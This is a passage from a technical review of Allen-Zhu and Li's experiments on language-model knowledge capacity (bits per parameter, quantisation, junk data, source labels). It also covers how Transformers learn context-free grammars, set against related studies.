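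Inverse search is different because it depends on the order of the text, and later training can supply text in the needed order. GPT-3 learned to name people from their descriptions by fine-tuning alone, as long as the fine-tuning text put the description first. Training the skill on some people did not make it work for others. Adding reversed text during pretraining is still more practical, because most of a model's facts come from pretraining, and teaching it many new ones later can damage those it already has.

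## How many bits of knowledge a parameter can hold

A model's size limits how many facts it can learn in pretraining. In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit in bits. Their GPT-2 models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The experiments support the 2-bit figure well for synthetic data like theirs, but the comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks also depends on a guess about how much knowledge those texts contain.

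### Counting the bits in a corpus

Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birth date, October 2, 1996). Many questions in tests of world knowledge reduce to such triples, such as (Teton Dam, collapse date, June 5, 1976). The number of bits in a triple depends on how many values the attribute can take, so a passport number contains more bits than a gender.

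Because a person's attributes are independent, their bits add up.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The city of work adds no bits, because the employer determines it. The model also has to learn which names occur in the corpus. There are N₀ = 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million possible names, and identifying the N that occur takes about log₂(N₀/N) bits per person. With ten million people, that is log₂ 16 = 4 bits each. The corpus contains 10 million × (47.6 + 4) = 516 million bits, so at 2 bits per parameter a model needs about 258 million parameters to store it.

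To find out whether the result depends on the biographies, the researchers also generated more abstract people with K numbered attributes, such as "ID 7". Each value consists of C chunks. The program picks each chunk from D possible strings, and each string has L tokens from a vocabulary of T. Describing such a corpus takes at most

log₂ binom(N₀, N) + N·K·C·log₂ D + K·log₂ binom(Tᴸ, D)

bits, where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first term covers which names occur, the second which value each person has, and the third which D strings each attribute can take. For the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li drop the third term, as if the model knew the lists of cities and universities beforehand.

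### From a model's loss to stored bits

Like the researchers in the study of learning phases, Allen-Zhu and Li measure the loss only on the tokens that carry knowledge, which here include the names. They add it up over a person's attributes, so the no-knowledge baseline is 47.6 bits. What the model has stored is the amount by which its loss falls below the baseline, which for names is log₂ N₀:

stored bits = N · (log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name) + N · (47.6 − ℓ_values).

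Here ℓ_name is the average loss on a person's name, and ℓ_values is the average loss on all of a person's attributes together. If ℓ_values is 7.6 bits, for example, the model has stored 40 of the 47.6 bits about the average person. Confident wrong answers can push ℓ_values above 47.6 bits, which makes this count negative. Even a perfect model has ℓ_name = log₂ N, because any of the N people could come next. The capacity ratio is the number of stored bits divided by the number of parameters.

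The researchers' Theorem 3.2 justifies the formula by a counting argument. Suppose a corpus consists of N random integers from 1 to T, so there are Tᴺ possible corpora. Only the parameters carry information from the corpus to the model's answers, so a model that can learn any of these corpora perfectly needs a different parameter setting for each one. If W is the set of possible settings, it takes log₂|W| bits to write the parameters down, and this must be at least N·log₂ T. If the model is only partly right, each number adds log₂ T minus the loss on it, in bits, to this lower bound.

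The theorem extends this to corpora in which the model also has to learn the names and the possible values. Leaving out lower-order terms, it states that, on average over random corpora,

log₂|W| ≥ N·[log₂(N₀ − N) − ℓ_name] + N·K·[C·log₂ D − ℓ_value] + K·D·[log₂((Tᴸ − D)/D) − ℓ_first],

where ℓ_value is now the average loss on a single value and ℓ_first the loss on its first chunk. For a perfect model, this lower bound nearly equals the upper bound above, so the measure misses very little. The corpus has to be random, because someone could build a fixed corpus into the design of a model with no trainable parameters at all.

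The theorem also implies that a model whose parameters are stored in 8 bits can never have a capacity ratio above 8, because each parameter can take only 256 values.

### Two bits after 1,000 exposures, one after 100

The main experiment used GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and corpora of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each person came up 1,000 times, and the program again wrote a new biography each time. The best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. Models learned a corpus almost perfectly when it held no more than 1.8 bits per model parameter.

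The model trained on ten million people had 20 layers and 1,024 activations per token, or about 255 million parameters, close to the 258 million calculated above. Training took 8.5 days on 64 Nvidia A100 processors. To save computation, the researchers trained only one size of model on each corpus of two million people or more, so there is more evidence for smaller corpora. They chose that size so that the corpus held about 2 bits per parameter.

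The exact capacity ratio also depends on which parameters the researchers counted. GPT-2 has parameters for about 50,000 tokens, but the biographies use only 3,275, so they left out the parameters for the unused tokens. This gives the small GPT-2 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. Counting all of them would lower its ratio by almost 30%, though the difference shrinks in larger models.

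The ratio hardly changed with the type of text. For the abstract people, it stayed at 2 or above as the researchers varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50, the number of possible strings from 10 to 10,000 and the vocabulary from 20 to 40,000 tokens. It was slightly lower with 40 biographies of each person written by LLaMA-2, because LLaMA-2 had added irrelevant details that also took up space. It was also slightly lower when each person had a single biography that the model read 1,000 times. Rewriting text therefore doesn't use up capacity, which answers one objection to the advice in Part 3.1.

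Stored bits are not always usable. The models that read a single biography per person had nearly the same capacity ratio as the others, but Part 3.1 showed that such models can hardly answer questions about what they have stored. The researchers repeated the question test from Part 3.1 on the models trained on varied biographies, and these answered about as accurately as they completed biographies. Only models right at the capacity limit did worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

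With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, the best capacity ratio was about 1 bit per parameter. A thousand exposures don't necessarily require a thousand passes over the data, since a single pass over the web may include a well-known fact far more than a thousand times. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest interpreting the 100-exposure result to mean that models store rare facts half as efficiently as common ones.

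Models far below their capacity need fewer exposures. The model that learned 83,000 people from about 25 biographies per person had to store only about 0.1 bits per parameter. The last doubling, from 1 bit per parameter to 2, takes ten times as much training.

### Architecture and mixture-of-experts

The architecture made almost no difference after 1,000 exposures, but some models lagged behind after 100. The table compares each model with GPT-2 after the same number of exposures.

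| Model | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 bits per parameter | 1 bit per parameter |
| GPT-2 with feed-forward layers a quarter of the size | about the same | about the same |
| GPT-2 without feed-forward layers | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| LLaMA and Mistral architectures | about the same | about 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

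The third row is surprising because earlier studies of factual recall located facts in the feed-forward layers. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, but they learn them more slowly. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of models near the limit, the share of knowledge lost was much larger than that layer's share of the model. They compare this to a combination lock, in which the layers work only together, but the paper omits the details of the experiment.

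To find out why LLaMA lagged, the researchers changed it back towards GPT-2 one feature at a time. The main cause was the gated feed-forward layer. An ordinary feed-forward layer computes V·σ(Wx), where x is the input, W and V are matrices, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The gated version computes V·(σ(W₁x) × W₂x), where × multiplies two vectors number by number. It is less stable to train, and replacing it with the ordinary version closed the gap in large models. Since the gap disappeared after 1,000 exposures, the gated layer seems to slow learning rather than limit how much a model can hold.

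The biographies have since become a standard test of architectures. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu uses the 100-exposure version to compare Transformers with linear models, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the 1,000-exposure version to models that run the same layers several times.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with several smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token through only one or two of them, which reduces computation. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts per layer, a token used 8.8% of the parameters. But the capacity ratio, counted over all parameters, fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures. The model can therefore store facts in nearly all of its experts, even though it uses few of them for each token.

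Tests of models trained on natural data gave a similar result. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint from the company Pine AI, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 open models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among the mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used to process each token explained 41%.

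### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Companies often shrink a trained model by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a few values. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, using an existing method called GPTQ.

Rounding the parameters to 8 bits (int8) left capacity unchanged, even in models that were full. These models stored 2 bits of knowledge per 8-bit parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, less than a fifth of the maximum. The loss was worse for the abstract people whose values came from many long strings. The researchers suggest that a good 4-bit model may need quantisation during training, but they tested only one quantisation package, applied after training.

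### When most of the text is junk

Web text contains many facts that no model needs to learn, such as the serial number of a random product. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took only one training token in eight from biographies of the people whose facts they tested. The other seven came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. In the smallest experiment, which tested facts about 50,000 people, most of the 100 million never appeared in training, and the model could learn next to nothing about them.

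The useful text still appeared 100 times, so the model trained eight times as long as it would have without junk. But its capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. Training even longer helped, but took much more compute. The table compares each mixture with a baseline of 100 exposures and no junk.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures of useful text | Capacity for useful facts |
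|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | unchanged |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | unchanged |

The fourth mixture took 80 times as much training as the comparison without junk and still stored less.

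Repetitive junk did no harm, probably because the model soon learned all 1,000 people and its predictions then needed little correction. With the 100 million people, the model never stopped making errors. Each of their biographies pushed the parameters towards facts that hardly ever came up again, which probably disturbed what the model had stored about the people in the useful data.

In the last two rows, the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography. The loss of capacity fell from 20-fold to 2-fold, even though the model was never given the token's meaning. Without the token, the model can distinguish useful biographies from junk only by recognising the name, whereas the token lets it learn that the facts that follow recur and are worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every web page.

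Useful and junk text are probably harder to tell apart in this experiment than on the web. The useful and junk biographies come from the same templates, whereas a product listing looks quite unlike an encyclopedia article. A model trained on web text can already separate many kinds of page without labels, so we should expect labels to help less there.

### Source labels on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on natural data. They put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the model would also work without domain names. Most of their comparisons use a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The table gives average scores on ten tests, including MMLU.

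| Label in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Domain name, also in the last 10% | 50.3 |

Adding labels helped about as much as adding 50% more text. Labels also helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and models trained on two other web corpora. Random strings worked as well as real domain names, which is consistent with Part 3.3, where the marker also had no meaning. It seems to be enough for the label to group pages from the same source.

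The average gain that Gao and colleagues report doesn't show that labels increase the number of facts a model stores. MMLU, the most factual of the ten tests, rose by only 0.2 points, and most of the gain came from two other tests. They trained one model per setting, although they argue that chance has little effect on their results. They describe their setup as fundamentally different from the two-source experiment in Part 3.3. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose, or that the labels may help it organise a varied corpus.

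In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of pages that a classifier had rated as educational. With full web addresses as labels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. A detailed quality score helped about as much, but the same score rounded to one of three levels made no difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that labels work mainly by marking good sources, because the corpus contained only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 out of 5, which left little junk for the score to identify. By the end of training, using addresses and quality scores together was no better than using neither.

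Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses an artificial corpus with controlled labels. Models trained with the labels became worse at inferring the type of text from a short passage. This fits the last row of the table, in which a model trained only with labels did badly on tests without them.

### Why other estimates of capacity differ

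The most widely cited alternative to 2 bits per parameter is 3.6, from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048, so each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. They subtracted the model's loss on the strings from the strings' total information, much as Allen-Zhu and Li do with biographies, and increased the number of strings until the amount stored stopped rising. The models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

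Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their figure of 2 bits per parameter from the loss and tested quantisation separately. Morris and colleagues incorrectly write that the figure came from quantisation. There are better explanations for the gap between the two papers' figures.

The estimates from random strings and biographies differ partly because they count different things. Every token in a random string counts as stored information, but only the names and values in a biography do. The model trained on biographies also has to store the sentence templates, the lists of cities and employers, and a way of finding the right fact when it has read only a name.

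The studies also differ in length of training. The largest model that Morris and colleagues list, with 6.9 million parameters, can hold about 36,000 of their strings. Over a million steps of 2,048 strings each, it would read each of those 36,000 strings more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures. They think longer training may add nothing, but they did not test anything close to 50,000.

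Both groups worked with artificial text, so the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not come from models trained on natural data. When Morris and colleagues turned to web pages, they had to separate memorisation from generalisation. They counted text as memorised only where a model predicted it better than a reference model trained on far more text. As they enlarged the training set, the amount memorised rose until the model was full, then fell because the model began to learn common patterns instead of storing individual pages.

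By this definition, the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States would mostly count as generalisation, since the reference model has learned it too. Part 3.3 would count it as knowledge. So the two studies measure nearly the same thing on random data but different things on natural text.

The measured capacity also depends on the method. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much the small matrices added in LoRA fine-tuning can store when a pretrained model learns random strings. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it found 2.00 bits per added parameter, which it treats as a lower bound. The measure counts a string only once the model has compressed it below 704 bits, and it gave zero for some smaller models with a large dataset, even though their loss on random strings had fallen. *Local Redundancy* (2026) made the same kind of measurement in other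 fields and reports 1.7 bits per parameter for a time-series model and 1.0 for an image classifier.

| Study | What the model stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented people, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented people, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |
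| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in added matrices | at least 2.0 |
| *Local Redundancy* | Random time series | 1.7 |
| *Local Redundancy* | Random image labels | 1.0 |

Theoretical results also show that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but they don't yet predict the number of bits per parameter. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a Transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can recall every fact if the number of parameters in either layer grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. This supports the finding that GPT-2 can store facts without feed-forward layers. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extends such results from what a Transformer could store to what it learns in training.

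The logarithmic factors can be large. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a proof that a single matrix with d² parameters can store n associations when d² is much greater than n·(log n)⁴. For a million associations, (log n)⁴ is about 36,000 with natural logarithms, so this kind of guarantee is far too loose to distinguish 2 bits per parameter from 3.6.

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) defines bit complexity as the number of bits needed to write down a parameter, which is different from the capacity ratio. In the experiments with 8-bit parameters, the bit complexity would be 8, while the capacity ratio was 2.

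### Seven billion parameters against Wikipedia and the textbooks

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this with the 4.5 billion words of English Wikipedia in early 2024 and at most 16 billion words of English textbooks. They estimated the textbook total from publishers' catalogues, assuming no more than 100,000 distinct books of 160,000 words each. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but give no calculation to support this.

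The guess amounts to less than 0.7 bits per word. Anya's biography has 54 words and carries 47.6 bits, or about 0.9 bits per word. If Wikipedia and the textbooks were as dense, they would hold 18 billion bits and fill a model with 9 billion parameters. The figure would be lower because textbooks use many words to explain a single idea and both sources contain repetition, but lists of dates and populations would raise it. The guess could be right, but a modest error would mean that the two sources hold too much to fit in a 7-billion-parameter model.

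The 2 bits per parameter are also a best case, requiring 1,000 exposures to every fact and no junk in the training data. Reading 20.5 billion words 1,000 times comes to 20.5 trillion words, more than the 15 trillion tokens that Morris and colleagues give for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Facts that the texts repeat would need fewer passes. After 100 exposures, the model would hold only 7 billion bits. A general model also needs some of its parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else in its training text.

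A separate estimate for real facts is much less optimistic. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) fits a formula to the number of facts that models of different sizes memorise. By this formula, storing everything in Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. At the 1 bit per parameter that Part 3.3 found for 100 exposures, such a model would hold about 70 times as many bits as the guess allows for Wikipedia and the textbooks. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because Wikidata is a different collection of facts and the study also found that models store redundant facts inefficiently. But the answer depends a lot on which facts we count.

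Tests by Bojie Li help explain why storage that grows in proportion to model size can yield only modest gains on benchmarks. Across models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on his factual questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The test partly produced this relation, since he dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. Still, the pattern makes sense if larger models mostly add facts that are rarer on the web, because few questions ask about them. LLaMA-70B may therefore store many more facts than LLaMA-7B, even though the gap between them on the test of world knowledge is modest.

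## Context-free grammars: learning nested structure

Besides facts, a language model has to learn the nested structure of sentences, computer programs and equations, such as phrases inside clauses and brackets inside brackets. In Part 1 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2 models on strings from artificial grammars whose structure is much harder to work out than that of English. The best models wrote new strings that almost always obeyed the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that the models work out the structure much as a textbook algorithm does, but the evidence for this is less direct.

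### How a grammar generates a string

A context-free grammar is a list of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols. Symbols that rules can replace are called nonterminals, and the rest, which make up the finished string, are called terminals. Generation starts from one nonterminal, called the root. The grammar is context-free because a rule can be applied to its symbol regardless of the symbols around it.

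The grammar of balanced brackets has one nonterminal, s, which can become s s, (s) or nothing. To derive the string(()), we replace one s at a time:

s → s s → (s) s → s → (s) → ((s)) → (()).

The grammars in Part 1 have only three terminals, the digits 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the two lowest levels of the hardest grammar, with letters replacing the paper's numbers for the nonterminals.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
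|---|---|
| A | 2 2 1, or 3 2 2, or 3 1 2, or 3 2 |
| B | 3 1 1, or 1 2, or 3 3 1 |
| C | 1 2 1, or 3 3, or 1 1 |
| D | B C C, or C A C, or A C C |
| E | B B, or C A, or C A A |
| F | A C A, or C B, or B B C |

A program expands each symbol by choosing one of its replacements with equal probability. Starting from E, it might choose B B, then replace the first B with 3 3 1 and the second with 1 2, which gives 3 3 1 1 2. The full grammar has three more levels above D, E and F, each with three symbols, and a root at the top.

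### Why parsing needs a table

Parsing is the reverse task of finding the rules that produced a string. If a string begins 3 3 1, these tokens could form a B, or 3 3 could form a C and the 1 could start something else. The string 3 3 1 1 2 splits into 3 3 1 and 1 2, which makes B B and therefore E. In 3 3 1 2, reading 3 3 1 as a B would leave a 2 that matches nothing, so the string splits into 3 3 and 1 2, which makes C B and therefore F.

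A string is locally ambiguous when many stretches of it fit several symbols, even though the whole string usually has a single correct tree. A parser that commits to the first match may make an error that shows up only much later, and trying every combination takes exponential time. Dynamic programming avoids both problems by analysing each stretch once, storing the result, and combining stored results to analyse longer stretches.

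Let DP(i, j, a) be true if symbol a can produce tokens i + 1 to j. If a rule replaces a with b c, DP(i, j, a) is true whenever DP(i, k, b) and DP(k, j, c) are both true for some k between i and j. Applying this to 3 3 1 1 2 gives the following table.

| Tokens | Text | Symbol that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 3 | C |
| 2–3 | 3 1 | none |
| 3–4 | 1 1 | C |
| 4–5 | 1 2 | B |
| 1–3 | 3 3 1 | B |
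| 2–4 | 3 1 1 | B |
| 3–5 | 1 1 2 | none |
| 1–4 | 3 3 1 1 | none, since no rule gives C C |
| 2–5 | 3 1 1 2 | none |
| 1–5 | 3 3 1 1 2 | E, from B (1–3) and B (4–5) |

Five short stretches match a symbol, but only two of them belong to the tree. A string of 300 tokens has almost 45,000 stretches, and the work of checking a string grows with the cube of its length. To generate a string, a program needs a second table that records which symbols can follow each prefix.

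### The grammars and the models

Allen-Zhu and Li focus on five grammars of increasing difficulty, each with three symbols at every level below the root. Every nonterminal has two possible replacements in the easiest grammar and three or four in the hardest. The hardest grammar's median string has 247 tokens, and its longest possible string has 729. Two other grammars, with up to 81 symbols at one level, were much easier because a larger set of symbols leaves less ambiguity.

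The models are 12-layer GPT-2 networks with 86 million parameters, trained on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings. The researchers roughly estimate that the hardest grammar allows at least 4¹⁰⁰ strings of about 300 tokens, so a test string has practically no chance of appearing in the training data. They ran each experiment only once so they could use their computing power on more grammars and settings.

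The basic test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a new string, or nothing, and has it write the rest. The answer counts only if the complete string belongs to the grammar. This standard is strict, since a model that made one fatal error per thousand tokens would correctly complete only about 82% of strings that needed 200 more tokens. Models with modern position encodings were nearly perfectly accurate on all the grammars, while the original GPT-2 design did poorly on the two hardest.

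A model could pass this test by repeating a few memorised patterns, so the researchers also measured variety. If a model chooses among S equally likely possibilities, M samples contain about M²/(2S) repeated pairs. The researchers found no repeats among 20,000 samples, which suggests hundreds of millions of possibilities, more than the model has parameters. For the hardest grammar, this held even when they compared only the sequences of symbols two levels above the terminals.

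Varied and correct strings could still come in the wrong proportions, for example if the model favoured short ones. The researchers therefore compared the model's probability p for each next token t with the true probability p*, which a program can calculate exactly from the grammar. They averaged

Σₜ p*(t | prefix) · log [p*(t | prefix) / p(t | prefix)]

over many positions. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They also checked how often each symbol appeared at each position, and the models matched the grammar closely, again except for the original GPT-2 on the hardest grammars.

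### Reading the tree from the activations

The training text contains only terminals, with no labels for the tree. To test whether the models had learned the tree anyway, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe to predict which nonterminal each token came from at each level. The probe takes a weighted sum of the last layer's activations across the string, with weights that depend only on position. The table shows its accuracy on the hardest grammar.

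| Level of the tree | GPT-2 | GPT-2, relative positions | GPT-2, uniform attention | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the terminals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Second | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| Third | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Fourth | 88.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Just below the root | 85.9% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

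The untrained column is a baseline, since a probe can do fairly well just by learning which symbols are common at which positions. Probes on the trained models do much better at every level, though the gap is smallest near the root. On the easiest grammar, the probe was right every time at all five levels.

The models also store this information at the last token of each phrase, which is the first point at which a model reading from left to right has seen the whole phrase. The probe could predict a phrase's symbol from the activations at that token, either alone or with those at its immediate neighbours. In 3 3 1 1 2, the activations at the third token would show that a B has just ended, and those at the fifth would show that both a B and an E have. The neighbours help because the symbol is sometimes ambiguous until the model has read a little further.

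To show that this did not depend on all branches of a tree having the same length, the researchers built grammars in which a symbol can also turn into just one other symbol, which makes some branches shorter. The models learned these grammars almost perfectly, and the probing result held for the family of grammars whose strings mostly have only one possible tree.

### Attention between the ends of phrases

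If a model follows the dynamic programming recipe, at the fifth token of 3 3 1 1 2 it needs to combine the B that just ended with the earlier B, recorded at the third token. It should therefore attend from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase just before it.

The raw attention weights mostly depend on how far apart two tokens are, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight for each distance. The remaining weights were higher on tokens at the ends of phrases, especially when the attending token also ended a phrase, and highest when the two phrases were adjacent. Different layers and heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) showed this pattern at different levels of the tree. The same links help fill in the second table, because the model has to look back to the end of the preceding phrase to work out what can come next.

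Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, although they can't identify which version, since the algorithm can fill its table in a huge number of orders. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) supports this theoretically by constructing a transformer that doesn't need to be exponentially large. Layer by layer, its attention heads collect information from the parts of each phrase and identify the phrase's symbol. The proof shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't establish that training finds it.

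### What probes and attention maps cannot prove

The probes don't show whether the model uses the tree to choose the next token. Attention maps can also mislead. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied strings of balanced brackets of several types with a limited depth of nesting. Two-layer models that predicted at least 97% correctly had widely differing attention patterns, and few resembled the textbook method, which keeps a stack of open brackets. A model using a stack might be expected to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, but these models typically did not.

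Wen and colleagues explain why so many attention patterns work. Inserting a matched pair such as [ ] into a prefix never changes which closing bracket must come next, so a model can succeed if the contributions of the two brackets cancel out. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the first layer, optimal prediction at every length requires this cancellation. Even uniform attention can satisfy this requirement. They also prove that pruning a large enough random Transformer can approximately reproduce any given Transformer, so inspecting one component in isolation may reveal nothing about what the whole network does.

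Part 1 is less exposed to this criticism because it averages over many heads and strings and combines attention with probing. But the table above shows a similar problem. In the model with uniform attention, the attention weights are fixed in advance and can't depend on where phrases end, yet the probe recovered the tree from it about as well as from the model with relative positions. Attention from one phrase end to another therefore can't be the only way to build the tree, so finding it in an ordinary model doesn't prove that the model depends on it. A stronger test would block those links, or change a stored symbol, and check whether the model's next tokens change accordingly.

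### Position encodings, uniform attention and encoders

Attention needs some information about the order of tokens. The original GPT-2 uses absolute encodings, which add a different learned vector at each position. Relative encodings make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Rotary encodings do this by rotating the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to each token's position.

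Relative position encodings worked best in Part 1, closely followed by rotary ones, which train faster. The researchers join strings together and cut them at random into 512-token sequences, so a token's absolute position is unrelated to its place in a string. Distances between tokens still matter, because phrases at each level of the grammar have typical lengths.

Relative and rotary position encodings had a clear advantage in an experiment with implicit grammars, in which each terminal stands for a set of words, as "noun" does in English. With 90 words, some of them in more than one set, the model with absolute encodings wrote a correct string from scratch 72.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the rotary version and 97.8% for the relative version. When no two sets shared a word, even the absolute version was correct at least 98% of the time. The models learned the sets by giving words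 from the same set similar embeddings.

A model whose attention depends only on the distance between tokens scored 90.1% on the overlapping sets. The uniform-attention model in the table is even simpler. Each of its eight heads averages over a fixed number of preceding tokens, from 1 for the first head to 255 for the last, yet it beat the original GPT-2 on the hard grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li say this result led to Canon layers, a small addition to the architecture that later parts of the series test. They also report, however, that both restricted models do much worse than ordinary ones on real text.

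DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT, did worse near the root, where the probe reached 77.5%, compared with 93.5% for GPT-2 with relative positions. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to DeBERTa's training task. A model can usually fill in a missing token by matching patterns in the 20 or so tokens around it, but to write a whole string it must keep track of phrases that began hundreds of tokens earlier.

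### Training on corrupted text

Real text contains mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested prompts that break the grammar's rules. They took the first 50 tokens of a correct string and redrew each at random with 15% probability. The model passed if its continuation fitted the original opening. The table compares models trained only on correct strings with models whose training data included corrupted ones.

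| Training text | Accuracy after a corrupted opening |
|---|---|
| Correct strings only | about 30% |
| Some strings with 15% of tokens redrawn at random | about 79% |
| Some with 10% of the nonterminals just above the tokens redrawn at random | about 82% |
| Some with 5% of those nonterminals replaced according to a fixed pattern | about 60% |

Whether a tenth or all of the training strings were damaged made little difference. The accuracies in the last three rows require a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a model trained on damaged strings almost always continued a corrupted opening with further mistakes, and mostly continued a correct opening correctly. With no opening, it produced damaged strings about as often as they occurred in its training text.

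Allen-Zhu and Li call this a mode switch. The model has learned both to write correctly and to write with mistakes, and the prompt determines which it does. They note that Llama and GPT-3 behave similarly when a prompt contains grammatical errors, but give no measurements.

Part 1 recommends including some low-quality text in pretraining, even though junk text was harmful in Part 3.3. The two results may not conflict, because the junk biographies were full of facts that hardly ever recurred, while the damaged strings in Part 1 mostly follow the same few rules as the correct ones. The grammar experiment doesn't measure how much a large share of low-quality web text would harm a model's other abilities.

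### The order in which models learn a grammar

The probes show that models learn the tree from the bottom up. After 2,500 of the 100,000 training steps, the probe could read the lowest level from the original GPT-2 with 99.5% accuracy, but near the root it did no better than with an untrained model. Accuracy at the top reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and was still rising slowly. Meanwhile, accuracy on the second-lowest level improved from 84% to 97.5%, so the model kept refining the lower levels while it learned the upper ones.

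*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that Part 1 and similar studies left open how training produces parsing and how much data it takes. Related theoretical work on simpler languages describes a mechanism that fits the bottom-up order. The network first groups short strings of tokens that relate in the same way to what it has to predict, then groups those groups, and so on up the tree.

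The order of learning also depends on the grammar. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained Transformers on random grammars with V symbols and only two levels of rules. In dense grammars, where a symbol has many likely expansions, the model first learned to predict a token from its sibling, the token that shares its parent. This took a number of steps proportional to V. After a plateau, it learned to use the whole context, which took a number of steps proportional to V³. In sparse grammars, where a few expansions dominate, the model learned everything at once, in a number of steps proportional to √V.

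*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) also found that small Transformers tended to reduce their errors on many parts of a grammar in parallel, rather than in stages. Its analysis leaves out ambiguous grammars, in which a string can have several trees, and its results don't rule out the slow climb that the probes found in a locally ambiguous grammar.

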